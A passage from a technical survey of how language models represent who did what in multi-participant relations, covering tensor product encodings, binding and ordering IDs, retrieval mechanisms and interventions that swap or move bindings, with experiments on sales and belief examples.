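Unbinding the seller returns Ana + Carla, and unbinding the buyer returns Ben + Dan. Both answers are correct, but $M$ would be the same if Ana had sold the bike to Dan and Carla had sold the car to Ben. Ana could have sold either item to either buyer, with Carla selling the other item to the other buyer, so four different pairs of sales share this matrix. With three sales and nine different participants, 36 sets of sales share a matrix.

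One remedy is to include the event index from the previous section as a third factor. If sale $k$ has the index vector $e_k$, the encoding is:

$$T = \sum_k \sum_i f_{ik} \otimes r_i \otimes e_k$$

This is a three-dimensional block of numbers. Multiplying it by the dual of $e_1$ removes the second sale and leaves the ordinary matrix for the first.

A reader who does not know which sale involved the car needs two steps to find out who bought it. First, the reader unbinds the thing sold, which gives car ⊗ $e_1$ + bike ⊗ $e_2$, and multiplies this by a vector that gives 1 with the car and 0 with the bike, leaving $e_1$. Second, the reader uses $e_1$ to pick out the first sale and unbinds its buyer, Ben. The second step multiplies $T$ by $e_1$, which the first step extracted from $T$, so the lookup is quadratic in $T$ and a linear probe cannot do it.

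Another remedy drops the roles and multiplies the participants by one another:

$$T' = \sum_k \text{seller}_k \otimes \text{buyer}_k \otimes \text{thing}_k$$

Each filler's position in the product now marks its role. Multiplying by the duals of Ana and Ben gives the car directly, without an index, and this encoding also separates the two sets of sales that had the same pairs. Its drawback is its size. The table assumes fillers with 64 entries, four roles (the fourth is the price) and three event indices.

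| Encoding | Numbers needed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Filler × role | 64 × 4 = 256 | Mixes up participants of different events |
| Filler × role × event index | 64 × 4 × 3 = 768 | Exact for up to three events |
| Seller × buyer × thing | 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 | Exact for up to 64 fillers, and has no place for a price |

A token's vector in Llama 2 has 4,096 entries, enough for five copies of the version with an event index, while the full product would need 64 such vectors. Including the price would increase the full product to almost 17 million numbers, whereas a fourth event adds only 256 numbers to the indexed version.

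An event index's smaller size makes it look much more plausible than a full product, but size is weak evidence about what a trained model does. A model has a vector for every token, so it does not have to fit everything into one vector, and it could store a compressed version of a product that is too large to write out.

### Compressed products

The best-known way to compress is *circular convolution*, which turns two vectors of length $n$ into a third vector of length $n$:

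$$(f \circledast r)_k = \sum_j f_j\, r_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

The outer product of two three-entry vectors has nine entries, and convolution adds them up in three groups of three. If entries are numbered from 0, the first entry of the result is $f_0 r_0 + f_1 r_2 + f_2 r_1$. Elementwise multiplication is more drastic and keeps only the diagonal of the outer product.

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) describes the trade-off. The vectors stay the same length however many one combines, but unbinding returns only an approximation of the filler, so one has to compare the result with all the known fillers and choose the closest. The more bindings a vector holds, the more they interfere with one another.

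Compression does not solve the problem of the second sale, because convolution distributes over addition just as the outer product does. Two sales still collapse into (Ana + Carla) ⊛ seller and the corresponding terms for the other roles. Convolving the three participants with one another would take only 64 numbers for the triple, but convolution does not depend on the order of its factors, so Ana ⊛ Ben ⊛ car would be the same whichever of the two sold the car. Keeping the roles requires marking each participant before combining them, for example by shuffling its entries in a way that depends on its role.

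McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes of this kind are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map. A test for this general form can therefore succeed on a network that uses any of them, but it will not show which one.

### Attention as a lookup by role

Dhayalkar argues that attention does something close to computing and storing a tensor product of two vectors, though no component of a transformer does exactly this. On this reading, a token's key represents its role, its value represents the filler, and a query is a cue for the role being sought. The attention weights perform a soft version of unbinding, and the residual stream adds up the results.

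The resemblance is easiest to see if we leave out the step that makes the weights positive and has them sum to one. A head with query $q$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ then outputs

$$\sum_j v_j\,(k_j \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q$$

which is the unbinding formula, with values as fillers, keys as roles and the query as the dual vector. Dhayalkar expects the analogy to hold best when the keys are nearly perpendicular and the head attends to few tokens. When attention spreads over many tokens, the output is a blend of fillers.

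This is a conceptual proposal. Supporting it for sales would require finding heads whose keys distinguish sellers from buyers, rather than the first name mentioned from the second. It also differs from the claim that a single activation has the form of a tensor product. In attention, the bindings stay spread over the tokens, and no single vector has to contain the matrix in the formula. A model could look up the seller this way even if the vector at the full stop had no tensor product structure.

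### An encoder that imitates activations

Zhang and McCoy test the claim about single activations. They build an encoder that receives only a list of filler-role pairs, such as (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object), and predicts the activation:

$$\hat h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here vec writes out the matrix as one long list, and $W$ and $b$ convert this list to a vector of the same length as the activation. Training keeps the network under study fixed and adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to make the predictions as close as possible to the real activations.

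Zhang and McCoy began with six small recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time into a single vector. Each network had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. They replaced each network's vector with the encoder's prediction and let the rest of the network produce the output. On average, the output was completely correct for 99.97 per cent of the sequences. The average R-squared, the share of the variation in the activations that the encoder reproduces, was 0.9385. One of the reversing networks had an R-squared of only 0.83 and still got every sequence right, so the part that the encoder missed was irrelevant to the task.

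For the sentences about actors, chefs and other occupations, R-squared was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained to summarise a text in one vector. For three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), it was 0.71, 0.64 and 0.74 at the full stop in the last layer. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse there because training does not require the vector at a full stop to summarise the sentence.

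For relations, it matters what is in the remaining 26 to 36 per cent. In the formula, changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" shifts the activation by the same amount whoever the object is:

$$W\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

No term in the sum represents the combination of this actor and this chef. If the model encodes information about that combination, the information ends up in the residual along with any noise, and R-squared does not separate the two.

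Zhang and McCoy checked that the shift has the right effect on a model's output. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor", and patching in activations from a sentence about a linguist should change this to "linguist". They computed these activations from the fitted shift instead of running the model on the linguist sentence. Across layers and tokens, the computed patches had almost the same effects as real ones, with correlations above 0.999 in all three language models. This is good evidence that the fitted vectors capture a change of subject. But a model that stored "linguist as subject" as a single unit would also show a constant shift, so the result does not establish that the models represent fillers and roles separately.

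### Linear probes as unbinding

If activations have this form, it explains why linear probes can read roles from them. Zhang and McCoy derive a probe from the fitted encoder in three steps. They first undo the linear map to recover an approximate matrix, then multiply by the dual of the role they want, and finally compare the result with every filler:

$$\mathrm{vec}(\hat M) = W^{+}(h - b), \qquad \text{scores} = F\,\hat M u_j$$

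$W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$, and the rows of $F$ are the filler vectors. Each step is linear, so together they form a linear probe that isn't trained on labelled examples of the role. The probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors and differ only in $u_j$.

For Qwen3-8B, the derived probes identified the subject 99.7 per cent of the time and the object 98.3 per cent, against 99.9 per cent for both trained probes. The gap was larger for the embedding model ModernBERT, where the derived subject probe reached 90 per cent and the trained one 99. Inverting $W$ is also difficult. In the number networks, $W$ compresses 4,096 numbers into 256 or 512, so no inverse can fully recover them. Zhang and McCoy found a correction that works well enough but say they have no principled explanation for it.

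A probe can fail to recover information that a network's vector contains. In one of the number networks, which reversed its input, a trained probe identified the first number only 66 per cent of the time. The network reversed every test sequence correctly, though, so its vector must have contained that number. Likewise, poor accuracy from a linear probe for the seller would not show that the model lacks this information.

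Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found the same kind of link in a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the state of the board from the model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one set of vectors for squares, another for colours and a matrix that binds them, and recovered the ordinary linear probes from its parameters. They suggest that the directions researchers find may be projections of something more structured. But a board position is a set of square-colour pairs, so the result doesn't show how a model would represent a third participant.

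### DISCOVER

McCoy and colleagues' version of the method, DISCOVER, fits the same formula and tests the fit by substitution, as with the number sequences. It adds a systematic comparison of possible roles. In a list of letters, a letter's role could be its position counted from the left, its position counted from both ends, or the letters on either side of it. As a control, all letters can have the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum.

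In ten copies of a network that reverses lists, roles based on positions counted from both ends gave the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time, while the plain sum failed. The scheme based on neighbouring letters did worse despite having 729 roles rather than 21, so extra parameters do not explain the success. The plain sum worked reasonably well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the input order does not matter, which shows that the method can also detect that order is missing or unimportant.

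They then analysed the vector at the full stop in five layers of each of seven language models, ranging from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. A language model does not normally turn this vector back into the sentence, so they trained a small transformer to do it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this decoder rebuilt every sentence from the real vectors, and it did just as well with vectors computed from the formula using the roles subject, verb and object.

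On sentences with passives, subordinate clauses and two clauses, roles based on grammar did much worse than word positions counted from both ends. McCoy and colleagues thought this might be because the decoder had to output the words in order, so they trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but word positions still did better. They conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly records the order of the words. Someone who knows the order and the grammar can work out who did what, but the vector does not seem to represent this directly. The perfect score for "subject" in the simple sentences may therefore reflect a role that amounts to "second word".

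Their most informative experiment used one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and no extra decoder. The model solved arithmetic, logic and Python problems and transformed sentences, for instance from active to passive. Before it answered, McCoy and colleagues replaced its vectors for the input with vectors from the formula, in every layer and at every token that varied between problems. With roles designed for each task, such as "adjective of the object", the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

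In the best-fitting version, each token's vector encodes that token and all earlier ones. An earlier word's role depends on its own position and on the position of the token whose vector encodes it, so "spy" has one role in the vector for "helped" and another in the vector for "poet". This version needs 1,130 roles for the passive task alone.

### Moving "clever"

Because the formula is a sum, one can remove a single binding and add another. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", this edit moves the adjective:

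$$h' = h - W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{subject adjective}}) + W(f_{\text{clever}} \otimes r_{\text{object adjective}})$$

McCoy and colleagues make the edit at every token and layer where, according to the fit, the binding is present. The model then behaves as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the task of changing the tense, edits that moved an adjective worked 98 per cent of the time. The average success rate was 90 per cent across 31 kinds of edit in all six tasks, including swapping two numbers in a calculation.

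Editing only a word's own vectors was almost as effective for replacing that word with another, but much less effective for changing its role. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its role is spread over the tokens that follow. A monitor that reads only the token "Ana" could therefore miss what Ana did.

Because word order explained the full stops so well, the edits might only have changed word positions. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, the edit moves "popular" from fifth word to eighth, but the grammatical change differs. If only position mattered, the edit computed for one sentence would work on the other. In the tense task, edits for this construction worked every time on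 their own kind of sentence and never on the other. The separation was weaker with relative clauses, where edits computed for the other kind of sentence worked up to 61 per cent of the time. So these edits act largely on grammatical structure, with some influence from position.

This is stronger evidence about roles than any of the fits, because the model's behaviour changes. However, moving "clever" only changes which noun the adjective describes, and the doctor is still the one who helped the lawyer.

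### Combinations missing from the fitting data

A close fit does not rule out atomic storage. DISCOVER also fitted a network with a random vector for every filler-role pair almost perfectly, as long as the test contained only familiar pairs. This is the reason for the test with withheld combinations described earlier.

McCoy and colleagues tested the tensor product formula on language models, using sentences with two clauses, each with a subject, a verb and an object. For each of the four noun positions, they chose a set of ten nouns to exclude from that position when fitting the formula. The formula did far better than chance in the middle layers of all seven models.

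The success depends on how one fits the formula. With enough dimensions, it can learn a separate vector for each pair, and then it does not generalize to new ones. McCoy and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that leaves unneeded dimensions empty. In trial runs on three of the models with five unfamiliar combinations at once, accuracy was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The penalty cannot create regularities that the activations lack, so the result is still evidence about the models. In GPT-OSS, the test succeeded for five of the six tasks and failed for arithmetic.

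Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on their own encoder. When they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, average R-squared for the embedding models fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. They did not repeat the test on the language models.

### From two arguments to three

Both papers show that a formula with separate fillers and roles can reproduce much of what is in a model's activations, but neither shows how a model represents a relation with three arguments. "The actor will see the chef" has three filler-role pairs, but one of the fillers is the verb, so the relation has only two arguments.

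McCoy and colleagues also supplied the roles. They acknowledge that a good fit shows that the chosen roles contain enough information, but that the model may use simpler ones. They specified the roles by hand because they wanted to know how models encode structure rather than which structure they encode, and they mention earlier work in which the method learned its own roles. However, someone who wants to know whether a model represents Ana as the seller needs to know which roles the model uses.

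Fixed templates make it even harder to tell what the roles are. When every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef", the subject is always the second word and the one who sees. "Second word", "subject" and "one who sees" then describe the same data, and no fit can distinguish them. McCoy and colleagues deliberately used fixed templates for the withheld combinations, so that a noun missing from one role would be missing under every description of that role. This makes the test of systematic binding cleaner but leaves open what the roles are.

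The sentences with two clauses come closest to the problem of several events. For these sentences, the formula has six roles, including "subject of the first clause" and "subject of the second clause". These roles keep the events apart only because the researchers specified the clause in each role's definition. The formula treats the two subject roles as no more alike than a subject and a verb, which leaves open whether the models combine a general subject role with a general index for the clause. One could test this by fitting the three-factor formula while withholding a combination of role and clause, such as all objects of second clauses.

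A version with three arguments could use "recommend", since any of the three people can fill any of the roles. The sentences would need to vary in word order ("Ana recommended Ben to Carla", "Ben was recommended to Carla by Ana") so that a person's position doesn't determine their role. They would also need to describe several events with overlapping participants, including different sets of events that yield the same role-filler pairs. The formula with roles alone predicts identical activations for these sets, so a decoder given its output can only guess between them. A decoder could succeed with the formula that adds an event index or the one that uses a full three-way product. These two formulas differ in which new combinations they can handle, so withheld data could help to tell them apart.

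The edits would also need to swap the recommender and the recipient in one event, rather than move an adjective. Researchers could then ask the model about that event and the others. If the model has bound the participants by event, only its answer about the edited event should change.

To fit a formula with event indices, a researcher has to assign each event an index. An obvious choice is to number the events in the order the text mentions them, and language models do represent the order in which items of the same kind appear.

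## Indices that mark which participants belong together

Suppose a text reads "Alice's home is the capital of France, and Bob's is the capital of Thailand." A model could keep the two facts apart by giving Alice and France one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To find Bob's city, it would find Bob's tag, look for the country with the same tag, and answer "Bangkok". Such a tag works as an event index, and it does not need to encode the kind of fact or who plays which role.

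### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, called these tags *binding IDs* and proposed that models simply add them. The vector for a country $a$ in the $k$-th pair would then be

$$h = f(a) + b_k$$

where $f(a)$ depends only on the country and $b_k$ only on the pair. Names would get their tags in the same way.

We can't observe $b_k$ directly, but we can easily estimate the difference between two tags by averaging the vectors of many countries in second pairs and subtracting the average for countries in first pairs. The parts of the vectors that represent the countries themselves cancel out, which leaves $b_2 - b_1$.

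Feng and Steinhardt added this difference to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which swaps the tags but not the countries. Before the swap, the model LLaMA-30B chose the correct one of two answers at least 99 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so at most 3 per cent of the time, nearly always putting Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original answers, as expected if the model only checks whether tags match. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

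The tags are not just token positions. The models in this experiment encode position by rotating the queries and keys in attention, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without altering the vector. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names or the two countries, the model's answers hardly changed. The tags also carry over between topics. In lists of three pairs, tags from sentences about who likes which fruit gave 80 per cent accuracy on the question about capitals, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the capitals task itself and 33 per cent for guessing.

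Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the model stored the option and its letter together at the option's last tokens, without a shared tag. The method assumes that binding is roughly linear. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) warns that experiments based on average differences may underestimate binding that is non-linear or spread over several subspaces.

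In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked what the tags consist of. They used lists of seven objects, each in its own box (coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M, a map in Box H and so on), and collected the vectors for the box named in the question. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors vary most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention. This signal is called an *ordering ID*.

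To test whether the model uses the signal, they moved the first box's vector along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model's answer for Box Z was the stone, and after two it was the map. The third step gave the map again and the fourth skipped an object, but the answers kept moving down the list. Adding filler words at the start shifts every later token, but it barely changed a box's place along the direction. The signal therefore tracks order rather than distance from the start of the text.

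However, Dai and colleagues found nearly the same signal when the text mentioned the objects and boxes as lying around, without relating the objects to the boxes. An ordering ID thus records order whether or not there is anything to bind. It works as a binding ID in these lists because the first object is always in the first box.

Most texts are less regular than this. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person and the pear is the second food. If the model counted people and foods separately, Carol and the pear would get different numbers. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) used such sentences to test whether models count this way or count facts. At the end of a question about Carol, the model's vector was closer to the average for questions about second facts than to the average for questions about third facts in 99 per cent of cases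 in Qwen2.5-7B, and in 96 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. These models seem to count facts, which makes the signal much more like an event index. However, this result is about vectors at the end of the question, not the vectors of the participants.

Zhou also computed the average change in this vector when a question switches from one fact to another, and added that change to the vector in questions about new lists of four facts, with new names and contents. Qwen then answered with the intended fact in 84 per cent of cases, Gemma in 54 per cent and Llama in 36 per cent, while adding random vectors almost never worked. Replacing the vector with the one from a question about the intended fact in the same list worked at least 92 per cent of the time in all three models. A code for "second fact" that is shared across lists therefore accounts for most of the retrieval in Qwen but much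 less of it in Llama.

### Retrieval by position, by partner and by pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) went beyond short lists of two, four or seven facts and tested lists of up to 20 groups. In nine of their ten tasks, each group has three entities. In a typical text, John puts some medicine in an office and Mary puts a toy in a kitchen. They found that order of mention is only one of three ways a model retrieves an entity.

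In *positional* retrieval, the model determines that Tim is in the fourth group and takes the answer from that group. In *lexical* retrieval, it looks for an item whose vector contains information about Tim. This works for "What does Tim love?" after the text "Tim loves tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and attention can copy Tim's identity to it.

Lexical retrieval cannot answer "Who loves tea?" because the vector for "Tim" was complete before the model reached "tea". But the vector for "tea" can contain a pointer, which is information that identifies the token "Tim". The word "tea" in the question can then retrieve this pointer, and the model can follow it back to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this *reflexive* retrieval because the pointer comes from the same token it points to.

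All three methods normally give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text with the same words in a different arrangement.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

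They copied the vector at the last token of the second text into the same position in the first text, where the model normally answers "tea". If the vector carries "second group", the model should now answer "jam", because the second group of the first text is about Joe and jam. It should answer "ale" if the vector carries "Ann", and "pie" if the vector carries a pointer to "pie".

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second question, so the patch might have carried over a finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", a word that does not occur in the first. A finished answer would make the model answer "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the layer they had originally chosen, but it did when they patched one layer later. The patches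 in the earlier layer thus carried a pointer.

With 20 groups of three, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, position explained only about 20 per cent of the answers. Many of the others came from groups near the right one, which suggests that the model's positional information was imprecise there. Lexical and reflexive retrieval made up for this. The model mainly used reflexive pointers for the first entity in a group, lexical retrieval for the last, and both for the middle one.

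This pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and held when the wording changed. Text length alone did not explain it, because padding shorter lists to the length of 20 groups barely changed the trends. But with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in a formula for the score of the answer from group $i$:

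$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, partner and pointer lead to in the patched run. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list, so it also adds to the scores of nearby groups. Each of the other terms adds to the score of only one group.

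They fitted the formula to patches covering all 8,000 combinations of the three groups and compared its predictions with the model's own probabilities on held-out combinations. The average similarity was 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical, which is the 95 per cent agreement they report. A formula in which position leads to exactly one group scored 0.44, worse than giving all 20 groups the same probability (0.50). Removing the positional term from the full formula lowered its score to about 0.67, so position still matters despite being imprecise. The formula has a separate lexical and reflexive weight for each place in the list, so it describes how the signals trade off but does not explain why.

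How much a model relies on position also depends on its design. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the test on 22 models. Thirteen use the same rotary method for encoding token positions in every layer, and the other nine vary the method between layers. Retrieval by position was the most common of the three kinds in all 13 uniform models and in none of the nine mixed ones. Its share ranged from 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 72B to 22 per cent in Gemma-4 2B.

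Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in this part of their design. Removing position information from the layers that can attend to the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.40 to 0.14. Zhou's results do not fit this pattern, since his vector worked better in Gemma-3-4B, a mixed model, than in Llama-3.1-8B, a uniform one. His lists had only four facts, which may explain the difference.

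Several recent models use mixed designs, so the ordering IDs found in older models may matter less in newer ones. Enouen and Galhotra found that a mixed design that omits position information from some layers was better than a uniform design at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at telling similar keys apart. This could be a problem for relations with overlapping participants. For example, if Ana made two sales, her name alone does not determine which sale a question is about.

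### One key or two

A *key* is a known item that a model uses to find an unknown one. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' texts, one key is always enough, because all the entities are distinct. The question "What did Mary put in the kitchen?" names Mary and the kitchen, but each occurs in only one group, so a model could ignore either one and still find the answer, the toy. The experiment shows how models retrieve a member of a group of three, but not whether they can use two participants together.

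Feng and Steinhardt came close to such a test. One of their examples has four statements, each about one person's hobby:

| Name | From Italy | From Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | arts | hunting |
| Samuel | swimming | sketching |

Finding out what Carol from Italy likes requires two keys here, her name and her country, because there are two Carols and two people from Italy. But each text in the experiment had only two statements, which shared one of the three terms. If both people come from Italy, for example, the name alone determines the hobby. Swapping the tags reversed the answers almost perfectly, regardless of which term was shared and which one the question asked for. Tags can thus link three items, at least when only one key varies.

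Could tags handle two keys? In principle they could, and they would not even need multiplication. Take sales A from earlier, and suppose that the vector for each good includes a tag for its seller plus a tag for its buyer. For the question "What did Ana sell Cy?", the model adds Ana's seller tag to Cy's buyer tag and compares the sum with each good by a dot product. If all the tags have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the result is the number of matching participants:

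| Sale | Seller matches | Buyer matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana sold Cy a car | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ana sold Di a boat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben sold Cy a boat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben sold Di a car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attention gives the most weight to the highest score, so the model can answer "a car". For sale B, the same calculation produces the answer "a boat".

This is consistent with the earlier proof that pairs cannot distinguish the two sets of sales. The pairs in that proof connect Ana with cars in general, whereas the tags here belong to one particular occurrence of the word "car", and the "car" in Ana's sale is a different token from the "car" in Ben's. The token is the additional object that the proof showed to be necessary, so it works as an event index.

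The scheme depends on word order. A good at the end of its sentence can collect the tags of both people, but a buyer mentioned before the good cannot collect the good's tag. To answer "Who bought a boat from Ana?", the model would have to combine the information at a later token or use a pointer.

### A grid of entities and relations

Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a lookup that needs two keys. Each of their texts has up to three entities and four relations. In one, a boot is manufactured in Mexico, designed in Jordan, exported to Turkey and banned in India, and a radio and a chair also have four countries each. This example comes from one of five domains, which include jobs and cities. Another language model rewrote the facts as short stories, 1,000 for each domain.

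Dai and colleagues numbered the entities and relations in the order the text introduces them. Jordan gets the pair (1, 2), for the first entity and second relation, and the country where the radio was designed gets (2, 2). They then used partial least squares regression to predict both numbers from the attribute's vector in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. This method finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with the numbers.

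Two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Along the first two, the attributes form a grid with a row for each entity and a column for each relation. R-squared was also around 0.95 for 13 discourse patterns in which different entities had different subsets of the relations, so the grid does not depend on every entity having all four. In the three simplest patterns, each relation occurs only once and is enough to identify the attribute, so only the more complex patterns show that the model tracks both indices.

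A grid on its own is weak evidence, because the regression is fitted to find directions that match two sets of numbers and will produce a grid whenever it succeeds. The interventions are more convincing. Dai and colleagues took an attribute's vector in the text, moved it towards 10,000 points across the plane of the grid, and recorded how highly the model scored that attribute as the answer to the question. The score was highest in one region of the plane and fell off smoothly around it. Each attribute had its own region, and together these regions formed the cells of the grid. In some domains a few cells were missing, probably because two dimensions were not enough to separate them.

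As a control, they disturbed the vectors within either the grid's subspace or a random one. Stronger disturbances in the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while those in the random subspace had little or no effect.

The steering experiments test the two keys, the relation index and the entity index, separately. The text about Sean, who now lives in Perm, also mentions Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The question has the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to". To answer "Berlin", the model has to get the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". When Dai and colleagues shifted the relation index at "Perm" by one, the score of Berlin fell and that of Jose's city for the next relation rose. Shifting the entity index at "Jose" favoured the corresponding city of the next person. Changing either index at the last token, where the model has to combine them, also had the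 expected effect. This is good evidence that the model looks up the answer with two keys that can be changed independently.

The example about Sean may have influenced how the model found the answer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied texts in which someone removes an object from a box. Without worked examples in the prompt, the removal also affected other boxes, in a way that depended on their position. With two worked examples, this effect was much weaker or absent. Dai and colleagues chose their format so that the model could not answer by copying a matching phrase from the text, but the same model might answer a direct question differently.

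It is also unclear how general the grid is. A regression fitted to one domain often did poorly on another, so Dai and colleagues added a translation vector to the activations before applying the regression. This vector is the average difference between the two domains for the same cell. If each cell gets its own vector, the translation moves the cell's average activation exactly onto the matching average in the other domain, however the activations were arranged before, so better predictions would not show that the two domains share a structure. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the translation vectors may contain information about the indices, since for some pairs of domains the vectors predicted the indices better than the activations did. For ordinary documents, the regression worked better the more a document resembled those used to fit it.

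Each fact in these texts is still a two-place relation, though, and one of the two keys is just the relation's name, such as "designed in". For a sale, both keys would have to be participants. Researchers could use texts in which several sellers each sell something to every buyer, and look for a grid with sellers in one direction and buyers in the other.

### An index as a kind of role

McCoy and colleagues' tensor product formula for sentences with two clauses has roles such as "subject of the first clause", where "of the first clause" is an index. In Dhayalkar's comparison of attention with unbinding, the tag on a token would also be a role. In this sense, an index is a kind of role, such as "member of the first fact".

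Indices that mark which participants belong together are not enough to determine who did what. In Feng and Steinhardt's texts, Alice is obviously the resident and France the place, so the model only needs to know that they belong together. In "Ana recommended Ben to Carla", all three people would have the same index, so the model needs something else to distinguish the recommender from the recipient.

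Dai and colleagues' relation index looks more like an ordinary role. When they shuffled the order of the facts about the second and third entities, the indices still followed the order in which the relations had first appeared. A regression fitted to the shuffled texts predicted the indices in the originals with an R-squared of about 0.8. Relations with similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another, also lay close together in the subspace, whereas a pure order number would not depend on meaning.

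The real disagreement is about how an index combines with the other information in a single vector. Suppose Ben is the buyer in the first of two sales. The two proposals are:

$$h_{\text{sum}} = f_{\text{Ben}} + r_{\text{buyer}} + e_1 \qquad\qquad h_{\text{product}} = W\,\mathrm{vec}\big(f_{\text{Ben}} \otimes r_{\text{buyer}} \otimes e_1\big)$$

Adding a tag works at Ben's own token, where there is only one person to tag. It fails when several people share a vector, because the sum does not show which tag belongs to which person. So a model might add tags at the participants' tokens and still need products at a full stop.

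The experiments so far do not distinguish addition from a product. In Feng and Steinhardt's swap, the same average difference worked for many countries, which seems to support addition, but a product would also shift all the country vectors similarly if they have a large part in common. A better test would compare the shifts for individual items and check whether the differences between them affect the answers. It should also estimate the tags from one half of the names and apply them to the other half, a precaution that *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) takes.

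Zhou's work bears on how roles combine with indices. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", he sorted the questions by which fact they concern and whether they ask for the lover or the loved one. The averages for these combinations explained 82 per cent of the variation in Qwen's vectors, 65 per cent in Gemma's and 70 per cent in Llama's. Because each combination has its own average, this fit would succeed with a sum or a product. The four averages for two facts and two roles could separate them:

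$$D = h_{\text{lover},1} - h_{\text{lover},2} - h_{\text{loved},1} + h_{\text{loved},2}$$

If role and index simply add, everything cancels and $D$ is zero. With a product, the difference between the roles multiplied by the difference between the indices remains, unless $W$ removes it. Dai and colleagues' regression cannot detect this remainder, because it predicts only the two index numbers and does not account for anything else in the activations.

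An intervention would also show whether the model uses the difference. From many texts like "Ana sold the car to Ben, and Carla sold the bike to Dan," a researcher could compute how a seller's vector changes between the first sale and the second, then add this change to Ben's vector and subtract it from Dan's. If indices are added, this should swap the buyers, and the model should answer that Dan bought the car. If the index is multiplied by the role, a change measured on sellers should not affect buyers, and the model should still answer Ben. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the tags for names and countries separately and did not try one kind on the other, so their results fit both predictions.

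A further test would use sales that share a participant. Suppose Ana sells a car to Cy and a boat to Di. If the model tags goods by seller and buyer, changing Ana's tag in the question should redirect questions about both of her sales. If the model instead gives each sale its own index, a researcher should be able to change one sale's index without affecting the other sale. Both tests require a text in which two participants are needed to identify the answer, as in some stories about characters' beliefs.

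## Beliefs about objects as three-place relations

"Bob believes the bottle contains beer" relates a believer, an object and a state. A model that stored only the pair (bottle, beer) would have to give the same answer about everyone's beliefs. If Carla believes the bottle contains coffee, the model would store two conflicting pairs, (bottle, beer) and (bottle, coffee), with no record of which one Bob believes.

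Linking each person to a drink does not help if the two disagree about two containers:

| Beliefs A | Beliefs B |
|---|---|
| Bob: the bottle holds beer | Bob: the bottle holds coffee |
| Bob: the cup holds coffee | Bob: the cup holds beer |
| Carla: the bottle holds coffee | Carla: the bottle holds beer |
| Carla: the cup holds beer | Carla: the cup holds coffee |

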